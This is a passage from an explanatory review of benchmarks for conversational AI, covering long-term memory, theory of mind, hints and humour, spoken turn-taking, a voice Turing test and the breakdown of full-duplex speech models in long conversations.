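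The table separates models that read the full history from systems that retrieve parts of it, and researchers' measurements from figures that companies publish about the memory products they sell.

| Test | Year | Full history | Retrieval or memory system | Seller's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 2024 | 37.8% | 41.4% | – |
| LoCoMo | 2026 | – | 83% | 91.6% |
| LongMemEval, 115,000 tokens | 2024 | 64.0% | 57.7% (easier version) | – |
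| LongMemEval, 115,000 tokens | 2026 | 22.2% (small model) | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| BEAM, 100,000 tokens | 2025 | 28.0% | 35.8% | – |
| BEAM, 100,000 tokens | 2026 | 24.4% (small model) | 56.2% | 81.5% (other questions) |

The 83% on LoCoMo is an average over the four question types that Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported for their own system in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*. The sellers' figures come from Mem0 for LoCoMo, *Memanto* (Abtahi, Rahnema and colleagues, 2026) for LongMemEval, and Joshi for BEAM. Joshi used 700 questions, whereas the 100,000-token version of BEAM has only 400.

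Using its own memory, ChatGPT answered 57.7% of 97 questions correctly, with conversation histories about a tenth of the usual length. GPT-4o, the model behind it, scored 91.8% on the same questions when it could read the whole history, so most of the errors came from the memory rather than the model.

The full-history scores for 2026 are lower than the earlier ones because Zhou and colleagues used a small open model, Qwen3-30B, and cut each history to its most recent 100,000 tokens. The 2026 scores don't show how well that year's leading models would do.

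LoCoMo is close to saturation, and its dialogues fit easily into a current context window, so a system can do well without any long-term memory. LongMemEval's shorter version is also approaching saturation. BEAM still leaves plenty of room for improvement, at least according to the researchers' figures.

### Extracts against original messages

Zhou and colleagues' study is the most useful comparison because the researchers had no memory product of their own to promote and used the same model throughout to write the memories and answer the questions. On LongMemEval, searching the original messages scored 78.0%, and the best of the six memory systems, LightMem, scored 64.0%. On BEAM the gap was small, 56.2% against 53.9%.

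The choice of search model made almost no difference on BEAM, but it changed the result on LongMemEval, where searching the original messages with a weaker model scored 63.2%, slightly below LightMem. A seller can therefore make a product look better than it is by comparing it with a weak search of the original messages.

Memory systems were better at declining to answer questions when they should. The best scored 76% on BEAM's unanswerable questions, against 61% for the best search of original messages. Memory systems also helped very small answering models, which do worse with long passages. But they can be slow and need a lot of computation. A-Mem needed nearly 1,000 calls to a language model and more than three and a half hours to process one LongMemEval history, whereas original messages need no such processing.

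A model can also do better when it reads only the relevant passages than when it reads everything. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 72% on LongMemEval's 1.5-million-token histories when Wu and colleagues' software chose what it read, but 64% when it read the benchmark's much shorter histories in full. Their best design stored the original exchanges and used extracted facts as extra search terms, which gets some of the benefit of extracts without losing the details.

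### When preferences change

A system can tell from a question like "What degree did I graduate with?" that it needs a memory and roughly what to look for. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) notes that in some tests, the prompt even states that the question is about memory. In conversation, people rarely give such a clear signal. A user who has mentioned a leg injury might later ask for weekend ideas without bringing it up, and the system would have to recall the injury unprompted.

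*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice that a fact about the user has gone out of date. One simulated user likes philosophical discussion in the Socratic style, in which the assistant asks questions instead of giving answers. She then mentions that she has become a chief executive, but not that she now prefers direct advice. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. The model must choose from five replies, one of which suits her old preference.

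The test has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation, or about 163,000 tokens. To make the changes in users' preferences realistic, the researchers surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks, before and after events they had planned. About 17.5% of the events clearly changed several related preferences, and the simulation uses a rate of 15%.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models, at 52.8%. Guessing would score 20%, and ten models scored below that. Models can do worse than guessing because the test includes only questions that five models all answered wrongly without seeing the history, so the most plausible-looking reply is usually wrong.

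All 25 models did worse when the preference had changed, but only by 2.7 percentage points on average. They also chose the outdated reply slightly more often than the other wrong ones. It made up 29% of wrong answers, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly. Most of the difficulty must have another cause, since models also did badly on preferences that had stayed the same.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that models fail to update. On 200 questions about changed preferences, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 63.5% with the full history. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help (27% and 58%), but adding one sentence that stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. The models did worse when they took notes on the relevant conversations and answered from those. The length of the history was apparently not the problem for these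 models, whereas GPT-4o had lost almost a third of its score on LongMemEval when it had to read the full history.

Retrieval didn't help either. Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52% to 42% when it read only the text BM25 retrieved. BM25 found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, compared with 22% expected from a random selection of the same size. Searching for similar text did no better than chance because a message about becoming a chief executive, for example, doesn't resemble a question about being liked.

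HorizonBench has no full human baseline. Three people each read a user's old preference and the conversation about the event that changed it, then chose the new preference from five options. The majority picked the intended answer for 52 of 60 questions (87%). Their task was easier than the models' because they didn't have to find the event in six months of messages. The eight misses also mean that some of the official answers are debatable. For example, a new chief executive might still enjoy Socratic discussion. Assuming that a preference has survived any one event would usually be right for real people, but the preference has changed in 59% of the benchmark's questions.

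### Ten real relationships

*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations. Ten people agreed to release all the messages they had exchanged with an AI companion over periods of 36 to 120 days, 27,218 in total. A language model reworded every message to protect their identities.

Only 3.4% of the users' messages depended on anything outside the current thread, but someone who sends 50 messages a day would still need the companion to remember something once or twice a day. When a message did depend on the past, the furthest message it needed was typically more than 2,000 messages back. A high average can hide an almost complete failure of long-term memory. Searching the five most recent messages found something useful for 96% of all messages, but for only 2% of those that depended on the distant past.

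Models were also bad at identifying when a reply needed information from earlier conversations. In the random sample of messages, a model that read each message and the three before it identified only 6 of the 40 that needed such information, and wrongly flagged 40 others. When models received ten earlier messages chosen without regard to relevance, they brought up the past in 61% of replies that didn't call for it. This matters because a companion that keeps mentioning an old injury would seem less like a friend than one that sometimes forgets it. Labelling the retrieved messages "memories" instead of "earlier turns" made models use them 10 to 14 percentage points more often, whether or not they were needed.

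Behnam and colleagues also had three AI systems, including Claude Opus 5.5, read each person's whole history and describe that person's character. The systems recovered 86% to 89% of the details in the reference descriptions, but for every 100 correct details they added 70 to 80 that weren't in the references. Language models wrote the references and people reviewed them, so some of the additions may be true details that the references missed.

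The study reports no human scores, so it isn't clear how well a friend would do at either task. Two of the ten people wrote or received 73% of the messages. The 3.4% figure could be quite different for other users or for a general assistant.

### How far to trust the scores

RealCompanion supports the objection that generated dialogues are unlike human ones. Given two questions written by the researchers, one that the conversation history could answer and one that it couldn't, a detector would pick the answerable one about 80% of the time. On real messages, the equivalent figure for detecting whether a message needed the history was 55%, barely better than guessing. Test questions evidently share more words with their answers than ordinary messages do.

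Tavakoli and colleagues make a related criticism of tests that join unrelated sessions, as LongMemEval does. They say the abrupt changes of topic make the relevant session easier to pick out. They gave each BEAM conversation a single continuous story, and people rated the conversations 4.6 out of 5 for realism. But a conversation can read naturally and still refer to the past far more often than real ones do.

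LoCoMo's reference answers are another weak point. According to *MemRouter* (2026), researchers usually leave out 446 of the benchmark's questions because they lack suitable reference answers. These are trick questions that the dialogue can't answer, so LoCoMo scores are weak evidence of whether a system admits that it doesn't know. If some of the remaining reference answers are wrong or debatable, score differences between the top systems may not reflect any real difference in memory.

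The grading method can change a score greatly. LoCoMo's official method counts the words an answer shares with the reference, so it penalises correct answers that are worded differently. Jin and colleagues' system scored 60% on simple questions by word overlap and 90% when a model judged the answers. Much of the apparent progress on LoCoMo since 2024 may come from the switch to model judges. The sellers' 90% scores can't be compared with the human 87.9% unless the grading was the same.

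Model judges can be reliable. Wu and colleagues found that theirs agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. BEAM's original judge, however, graded answers without seeing the question. Zhou and colleagues corrected this, which may explain some of the rise from 36% to 56% on BEAM.

Even the ranking of the systems is uncertain. On the same BEAM questions, Jin and colleagues found that SimpleMem scored 41% and LightMem 32%, while Zhou and colleagues found that SimpleMem scored 29% and LightMem 52%. Both teams used GPT-4o mini as the judge, but they did not use the same models to write the memories and answer the questions.

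A better answering model can also raise the score of an unchanged memory system. Abtahi and colleagues, who sell a memory product, acknowledge that scores increasingly reflect the model's own reasoning. To rule this out, researchers have to keep the model fixed, as Li and colleagues did in the study that described the missing arrival date. Their method searches again for facts that the first search missed, and raised accuracy on LongMemEval from 72.4% to 82.2% with the same stored messages, answering model and judge. Whether a gain comes from the memory system or the model matters to someone choosing a memory product, but it matters less for the Turing test, where the interrogator sees only whether the witness remembers.

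### Forgetting like a person

People forget most of what they hear in casual conversation, but forgetting earns no points on these tests. MemoryBank can let old memories fade, as people's memories do, but Zhou and colleagues turned this feature off for their comparison.

Human baselines don't always measure forgetting either. In Bianchi, Aslan and Saito's *DIALONG* (2026), people judged whether statements about a dialogue were true. They were about as accurate with longer dialogues as with shorter ones, but they could look back at the text, so the experiment tested how well they could search it.

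An interrogator who talks to the same witness over several weeks could use this difference. She might mention in the first week that her lentils took 35 minutes to cook, and ask in the fourth week how long they took. A friend would probably have no idea, while a system that searches the original messages might give the exact figure. The exact answer would be a failure to imitate human limits, like answering a difficult sum instantly. A developer could partly fix this by telling the model to be vague about old details.

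Forgetting the right things is harder. A friend who has forgotten that you ate lentils will usually still remember that you broke your leg, because the injury mattered. To imitate that, a system has to judge which facts are important to the user, as well as which resemble her latest message.

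## Understanding beliefs, hints and jokes

Suppose a chatbot suggests a cliff walk to the user with the injured leg, and she replies, "I'm sure the view is lovely," meaning no. To understand her, the chatbot has to work out what she thinks of the plan and why she would answer that way. Psychologists call this ability to infer what others believe, want and intend "theory of mind". People rely on it to understand hints, sarcasm and many jokes.

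### A false-belief story

The best-known test of theory of mind is a short story. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look when she comes back? She will look in the basket, because she last saw the marble there and nobody has told her it was moved. Someone who answers "the box" has confused what Sally knows with what the reader knows. Children start to answer correctly at about age four.

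*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the debate about machines to Michal Kosinski, who reported in 2023 that models such as GPT-3.5 passed tests of this kind. Kosinski used 40 newly written stories so that models couldn't have memorised them. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do.

Another 2023 study found that most models did worse than children aged 7 to 10 on some theory of mind tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) gave the same tests to GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with and without extended reasoning. Grok made the only mistake on the Sally-Anne stories, on a version about what one character thinks another believes, so these tests no longer separate the leading models.

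GPT-5 may even be too good at reasoning about other people's beliefs. People who know where an object is tend to overestimate how likely someone else is to look there, a bias called the curse of knowledge. An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no trace of this bias in GPT-5, and an interrogator could in principle use its absence to expose the model.

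### A speaker who leaves the room

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tests the same problem in conversation. In one of its 256 generated dialogues, Linda, David and Sally talk about Linda's new dog, a golden retriever, while Kailey is away getting coffee. When asked after Kailey's return what breed she would think the dog is, a model should answer that she doesn't know, because she missed that part. The model has the whole conversation as input, so it must answer without using the part Kailey missed, and no narrator points out which part that was.

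The test includes several questions about the same fact. The model has to choose between two descriptions of Kailey's belief, list everyone who knows the breed, and say yes or no for each person. It gets credit only if all its answers are right. The 2025 scores below come from a later study, as de Haan and colleagues report them.

| | Year of test | All answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 26.6% |
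| GPT-4o | 2025 | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 37.9% |
| o1-preview | 2025 | 44.4% |
| Graduate students | 2023 | 87.5% |

Progress looks slow, but the scores are imprecise. When Kim and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4 again four months later, it scored only 14.8%. The students answered just 32 sets of questions, so their true score could be anywhere from 72% to 95%. They also skipped the yes-or-no questions, which gave them fewer chances to make a mistake. Even so, o1-preview scored well below them. The table includes no model from 2026, so today's gap may be much smaller.

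### From belief to behaviour

A model may correctly identify what someone believes and still fail to predict what they will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions, each with two options: whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. Mary can't see into the can, so the correct answers are that she is unaware of the mould, that she will pay, and that paying was reasonable.

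| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4o's 15.3% means it usually judged Mary unreasonable for buying crisps she had no reason to suspect. Some models may have taken "reasonable" to mean "a good idea", which would make the judgement scores less worrying. The behaviour question doesn't have this ambiguity. Newer models didn't always do better. GPT-5 scored 20 points below o1-preview on behaviour.

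Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness helped a great deal, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour score from 67% to 97%. The result resembles those of the hidden-constraint tests, where models often had the deciding fact but didn't use it. However, the main character in every SimpleToM story is unaware of the problem. A model that always assumed ignorance would score 100%, so the reminder may partly have taught models which answer to give.

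*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found the same gap in three small models. Llama 3.1 8B recognised what characters knew 99% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 29% of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63%, and a little training on a similar question raised it to 70%. Gu and colleagues had measured 88% and 39% for the same model without help, so a ten-point difference on this test may be due only to the method.

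*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real conversations from counselling, emotional support and persuasion. In the first task, models read part of a conversation and chose which of four statements described a speaker's belief, emotion or other mental state. In the second, they saw only a description of the speaker's mental state and chose which of four similar continuations followed from it.

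| Model | Inferring mental states | Choosing the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93–95% | 15–17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92–97% | 20–38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98–99% | 80–87% |

Gemini improved on the second task in only about five months, from June to November 2025. On 20 of the continuation questions, two experts scored 100% and 80%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 80%. Yadav and colleagues' own figures therefore don't support the stark gap they describe between people and AI, at least for the best model.

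On the first task, untrained people scored between 24% and 32%, little better than guessing. Professional checkers had agreed closely on the answers, so the untrained group was probably not concentrating. Its scores therefore don't show that models understand people better than people do. The second task is also harder than real conversation, where a listener knows what the speakers have just said. Models did better as the researchers restored more of the dialogue.

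*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could make characters believe certain things, rather than answer questions about beliefs. The models did this by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. For example, a model could give Sally a false belief about where a marble is by sending her out of the room before moving it. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. However, changing the setting, such as from a hotel to a hospital, affected GPT-5's performance more than the humans'.

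The human baseline came from 40 people who had first passed two simple versions of the task. GPT-5's success is impressive compared with its 64% on SimpleToM, but its instructions specified which beliefs to produce, whereas the model isn't told that Mary's beliefs matter in the story about her.

None of these tests requires a model to get to know anyone. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues argue in *Position* (2024) that most theory of mind benchmarks are "broken" for this reason. They found that many open models could predict a partner's behaviour but struggled to adapt to it.

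### Inference or familiar patterns

The Sally-Anne story appears so often in books and papers that a model could learn its plot without learning to reason about beliefs. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to stories of this kind, such as making a container transparent so the character could see inside. GPT-3.5 still gave the answer to the original version.

De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories with seven alterations of this kind. Newer models handled five of them well. Claude scored 100% on those five with extended reasoning and 70% without it. But every model failed when the object was in plain view. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase in the same room. Adu will see the flower as soon as he looks around, yet every model predicted that he would look for it on the chest. In its reasoning, Claude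 called the story a "classic false belief task".

The researchers reply that this failure doesn't mean models lack theory of mind. They think the change is trivial only for someone who can picture the room, and that longer reasoning makes models more reliable at applying an ability they already had. Their study didn't test people on the altered stories. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) point out in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that adults sometimes fail such stories too. The models' failure alone therefore doesn't settle the dispute.

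Stories in which nobody is mistaken provide better evidence. If a model has only learned to answer "where Sally left it", it will give that answer even when Sally watched the marble move. The next table shows scores on a reworded set of Sally-Anne stories. De Haan and colleagues reproduce these scores from the same 2025 study as the later FANToM scores. The last column gives the selectivity measure from CORE-100, calculated as if every wrong answer named the other location.

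| Model | Right when the belief is false | Right when the belief is true | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 0.19 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 0.28 |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 0.36 |
| o1, high effort | 97% | 49% | 0.46 |

On false beliefs, o1-preview had a perfect score, but it also treated most of the true beliefs as false. Much of its apparent advantage over GPT-4o therefore came from expecting characters to be wrong. Later models may have corrected this, but finding out requires a test that also includes true beliefs.

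*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on two sets of problems with the same logical structure. In one, a character chose between a nearby box of fruit and a basket across the room. In the other, the character chose between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings matched only loosely, with a correlation of 0.48. The paper concludes that GPT-4o has no general theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions. However, people might also treat a long wait differently from a short walk, and the study compared GPT-4o with a set of rules for human reasoning, not with people's answers. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026.

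Sahin and colleagues studied how Qwen2.5-14B solves false-belief stories. They copied the output of individual attention heads, which carry information between words, from one story to another and measured how the answer changed. One group of heads signalled whether a belief still matched the world. A later group used this signal to look up either the old location or the new one.

Largely the same heads did this work when a photograph showed an object's old location and when a copied list in a computer program kept its old values. Adding the signal from photograph problems to belief stories changed the model's answers at least as strongly as adding the signal from other belief stories. The model is therefore doing more than reproducing the Sally-Anne plot, but the process it uses isn't specific to minds. In people, however, one brain region responds much more to false beliefs than to false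 photographs.

A general mechanism for spotting outdated information could explain both the successes and the failures. It would be enough for the story of Sally and her basket, but it would fail on the story of Adu's flower if it detected that he had missed the move but not that he could now see the result. This explanation is speculative, since the experiment covered simple stories and mainly one small model.

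### Hints and sarcasm

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it. "I ate some of the biscuits" suggests that some are left. What a reply conveys can also depend on the situation. Someone invited on a cliff walk might decline by saying, "I've only just got the plaster off."

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with people on several kinds of implicature. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, matched people's perfect score on the "some but not all" kind. Conversational hints were harder:

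| Conversational hints | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Made up for the test | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Naturally occurring | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

On the natural hints, every model except Llama did worse than guessing. Such low scores suggest a bias, perhaps a tendency to reject anything the speaker didn't state outright. Some of the high scores are also suspect, because models already tended strongly to read "some" as "not all".

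*DRInQ* (2026) tested how well people and AI models understand what a question implies, such as when "Do you know what time it is?" is a complaint. People averaged 89%, while most of the 12 models scored around 60%. Models trained to reason did better than chat models from the same developers. But *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o already interpreted a set of specially written messages much as people did. The tests differ too much to show how quickly models are improving, but they suggest that models still have difficulty with hints that depend on context.

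Written sarcasm is easier, at least in short stories. GPT-5 made no mistakes on de Haan and colleagues' sarcasm stories. Claude and Grok misread one in which a boy cleaning the kitchen spills flour everywhere and his father says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Both raised sarcasm as a possibility but answered that the father hadn't noticed the mess. The test had only a few sarcasm stories, so one mistake lowers a score considerably.

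Recorded speech is harder. In *SarcasmReasoner* (2026), the best model without task-specific training scored 63 out of 100 at detecting sarcasm on one set of recordings. A much simpler program trained for the task scored 70. The models tested without that training were fairly small open ones, so leading models may do better.

### Jokes

Evidence on humour is thin, and no one seems to have run a large blind comparison of professional comedians with the best models of 2026. In *AI Humor Generation* (2025), 32 people rated captions for pictures. Captions from a system designed to be funny averaged 2.27 out of 5. GPT-4o's scored about 0.2 points lower, and popular Instagram captions scored about 0.1 points higher, though this second difference was not quite statistically significant. In *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (2025), people rated memes made entirely by AI as funnier on average than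 those made with human involvement.

Models did worse at Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players improvise funny answers to a prompt. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025), people rated the models' answers below middling human ones. Models rated the same answers at least as highly as the best human ones, so using only models as judges would have suggested that models had caught up with people.

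People don't agree on what is funny either. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes without knowing where the jokes came from. All three agreed on only 32% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected if each had picked a winner at random. An interrogator who decides that a witness is a machine because its joke fell flat may just have a different sense of humour.

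## Spoken conversation: timing, interruption and voice

Testing speech goes beyond Turing's text-only test, but people have many of their everyday conversations aloud. Speech also carries information that text leaves out. If the user with the injured leg says "I'm sure the view is lovely" in a flat voice, her tone helps the listener realise she means no.

### How people take turns

In conversation, one person typically starts speaking about a fifth of a second after the other stops. This is too little time to think of a reply, so listeners predict when the speaker will finish and prepare their answer while listening. They also use what linguists call backchannels, such as "mm-hm" or "yeah", to show that they are following without trying to take over. Sometimes two people talk at once because one has interrupted or started a little early.

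A silence doesn't always mean that the speaker has finished. A user might say, "I could manage a walk," pause to think, and then add, "as long as it's flat." A voice assistant that replies during the pause may suggest a steep route.

Full-Duplex-Bench, a common test of turn-taking, measures mistakes like this. According to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), the first version plays recorded or synthetic speech to a model and measures how often the model takes the turn. The model should take it when the user finishes or interrupts, but not when the user only pauses or when a backchannel would be enough. A later version adds speech that overlaps with the model's own, such as a third person talking to the user.

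Detecting turns is hard even for specialised programs. *TurnBench* (2026) compared 14 systems, and the best recognised 84.5% of turn ends, with a median delay of 368 milliseconds. It recognised 94.5% of interruptions but took almost a second.

People also speak up uninvited, for instance to supply a word the speaker is searching for or to warn of a danger. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026) tested whether models do this when they hear a false statement or learn of a hazard, and found that they speak up when asked to but not when the situation calls for it.

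### Pipelines and full-duplex models

ChatGPT's original voice mode was a pipeline of three models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The first turned the user's speech into text, the second wrote a reply, and the third read the reply aloud. If each step waits for the one before, the delays add up:

delay = waiting for the user to finish + transcribing + writing + producing speech

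The wait comes from a turn detector, a small model that decides when the user has finished. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that the detector cuts the user off if it guesses too soon and makes the system sluggish if it guesses too late. A detector that waits for half a second of silence takes more than twice as long as a person would, before the other steps begin.

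A pipeline loses the user's tone in the first step. The transcript of "I'm sure the view is lovely" is the same whether she means it or not, so the language model must infer her meaning from the words alone. The model that reads the reply aloud must also infer the right tone from text.

ChatGPT's later Advanced Voice Mode used a single model that processed audio directly. This preserved more of the tone and shortened the delay, but the model still had to wait for the user to stop speaking. A full-duplex speech model doesn't have to wait, because it listens and speaks at the same time, as people do. OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, decides many times per second whether to speak, keep listening or pause. It passes harder questions to a text model such as GPT-5.5 and has to keep the conversation going until the answer arrives. Some of the tone may still be lost if the text model receives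 only a transcript.

Full-duplex models also have to balance replying quickly against waiting for the speaker to finish. *D2* (2026) tested Qwen3-Omni-D2, a full-duplex version of an Alibaba model that takes in sound in short chunks. The table shows the effect of longer chunks.

| Length of chunk | Average delay before replying | Pauses it waited through |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 0.52 s | 21.3% |
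| 160 ms | 0.54 s | 19.0% |
| 320 ms | 0.71 s | 25.5% |
| 640 ms | 1.01 s | 55.1% |
| 1,040 ms | 1.38 s | 61.6% |

With the shortest chunks, the model replied in about half a second but interrupted during nearly four out of five pauses. With the longest, it waited through most pauses but took about seven times as long to reply as a person typically does. The pauses were synthetic, so the model might do better or worse with real hesitations. People often avoid this trade-off because they can tell from the words and tone whether a sentence is complete.

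A pipeline can be almost as quick. *HiThink Turn* (2026) gave a pipeline a module that judges what the user intends, and the system replied in 0.625 seconds on average. However, a faster turn detector does not restore the tone that the transcript leaves out.

### A Turing test for voices

*Human or Machine?* tested nine voice systems in Chinese and English. In a recording studio, 28 volunteers held short conversations with the systems on everyday topics, such as a bad exam result or a sudden rainstorm. In many conversations, the researchers gave the system a role, such as the volunteer's mother, and told it not to mention its identity. They discarded conversations in which the system revealed that it was an AI.

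By mid-September 2025, 397 people had made 2,968 judgments in an online game. They listened to clips, typically of 20 to 60 seconds, and decided whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. The table shows how often they chose "human".

| Second speaker | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| Kimi-K1.5 | 30.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.9% | not tested |
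| Doubao-Pro 1.5 | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 20.0% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 13.3% |
| ChatGLM | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 | 6.7% | 16.4% |
| iFLYTEK-Spark | not tested | 14.0% |

All nine systems failed, although GPT-4.5 had already won most of its text games by then.

The English figures are uncertain because they seem to rest on few judgments. Across both languages, judges accepted 70.3% of the human speakers. This is so close to the Chinese figure that only about 2% of these judgments, or between 15 and 20, can have been in English. The English human score of 86.7% would fit 13 out of 15, and Kimi's 30.8% would fit 4 out of 13. If Kimi's score does rest on 13 judgments, its true rate could be as high as 58%. The Chinese results are much more certain, and no system scored above 23% in Chinese.

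The game also included dialogues from two text-to-speech programs, which read out both sides of a script in voices cloned from the volunteers. Some scripts were lightly edited human dialogues, and GPT-4o wrote the others. The researchers then added natural gaps and background noise. Nari Dia scored 37.8% in English, and Spark-TTS scored 25.6% in English and 36.6% in Chinese. These include the best machine score in each language, but they don't belong in the same ranking as the other systems' scores because the programs weren't holding a conversation.

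Even though these entries had lifelike scripts and natural timing, judges recognised the synthetic speech 64% of the time, so the sound of the voice must be a large part of the problem.

The test shows little about turn-taking. The researchers evened out the pauses and removed many human dialogues with interruptions, because many of the voice systems couldn't yet interrupt in the same way. Judges also couldn't ask questions. A live telephone call would probably have been harder for these systems, because judges would have heard their timing as well as their voices.

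Judges most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Jones and Bergen found no such advantage in text conversations. Regular users may simply have recognised the voices of assistants they had used.

### What gave the voices away

Thirty-six graduate students rated the dialogues on 18 traits to identify what made the systems sound like machines. The systems scored close to people on logic, pronunciation and remembering what the other speaker had said, although a clip of under a minute hardly tests memory.

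They did much worse on delivery. Their rhythm was too regular, they put little stress on important words, and they rarely said "um" or took an audible breath. They expressed less emotion than people did, especially in the voice. They also agreed, thanked and apologised too much, and their sentences sounded written. The paper's example is a system that responds to a plan to spend five days in Korea with "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!"

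Three experts who knew which speakers were machines reviewed these ratings and changed 29% of them, by an average of two points on a five-point scale. The final ratings may therefore partly reflect how the experts expected a machine to sound.

Dialogue length had no significant effect on how often judges recognised a machine (p = 0.31). But the dialogues lasted only about 20 seconds to a minute, so the result isn't evidence about long calls.

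Software can detect differences that people miss. A model the researchers trained on the 18 traits was right 96% of the time, compared with 73% for people. Some of the human dialogues came from existing collections, so the model may also have learned to recognise differences in the recordings. Nine general-purpose models averaged only 45%, and GPT-4o's audio version classified 143 of the 144 text-to-speech dialogues as human. Some recent voices can now be detected by a watermark, regardless of how they sound. OpenAI has put one in supported GPT-Live audio since July 2026, and anyone can check for it with a public tool.

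### Collapse in long conversations

Some full-duplex models stop making sense after a few minutes. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (Kim, Godiva and colleagues, 2026) tested five full-duplex models in two ways. The replay track took the 40 longest conversations from a collection of recorded human calls and played one speaker's side to each model for up to an hour. Every model heard the same speech, but the recorded speaker couldn't react to what the model said. In the adaptive track, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote replies to the model and a text-to-speech program spoke them. Each model had 40 of these sessions, each lasting up to 20 minutes.

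The researchers looked for three kinds of collapse:

- Repetition means that the model keeps reusing the same phrases. The researchers counted the four-word sequences in each stretch of 32 words, and flagged a model when at least 30% of them were repeats in two stretches in a row.
- Prolonged silence means fewer than three words a minute for two minutes in a row.
- Gibberish means a minute of speech that is largely uninterpretable as English, according to a model judge. In a check with eight human listeners, the judge missed some gibberish but never applied the label to normal speech.

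One PersonaPlex conversation went through all three. It began with a normal introduction, but after six minutes the model was repeating "you go back to your normal life". The model then fell silent, and at 13 minutes it said "core offensive of the core the good blue of the event seven".

The next table shows how many of the 40 replays led to each failure, with the average time at which it began.

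| Model | Repetition | Silence | Gibberish | Context full after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 26 (20 min) | 40 (9 min) | 40 (13 min) | never |
| PersonaPlex | 36 (10 min) | 34 (8 min) | 40 (13 min) | never |
| BayLing-Duplex | 22 (2 min) | 40 (7 min) | 36 (4 min) | 17.5 min |
| Lychee-FD | 15 (2 min) | 0 | 12 (5 min) | 10.9 min |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 0 | 14 (3 min) | 1 (3 min) | 5 min |

Silence is the least clear of these failures, because a good listener may say little while someone tells a long story. Gibberish is a clearer failure, and it also appeared in the adaptive track, in all 40 of Moshi's sessions and 39 of PersonaPlex's. Raon-SpeechChat had no failures in that track, but it can talk for only about five minutes before it runs out of context.

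### Why the models collapse

A full-duplex model fills its context window quickly because it produces output continuously, even while listening. Moshi and PersonaPlex run 12.5 steps a second and keep only the latest 3,000, so they discard each step after four minutes.

Kim and colleagues traced the gibberish to the loss of the very first step. Moshi's published training code starts every example with an empty memory, so in training the first step is always there. In a long conversation it disappears after four minutes. The researchers tested this explanation in several ways:

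- When they changed the length of the window, W, gibberish began after about 2.7 × W, even if the model heard only silence.
- When they kept the first step and let everything else scroll past as usual, none of the 30 test runs produced gibberish. Keeping any other single step failed in at least one run.
- When they played the same 90 seconds of audio to a model twice, it was far less certain what to say next after a long conversation than after a fresh start.

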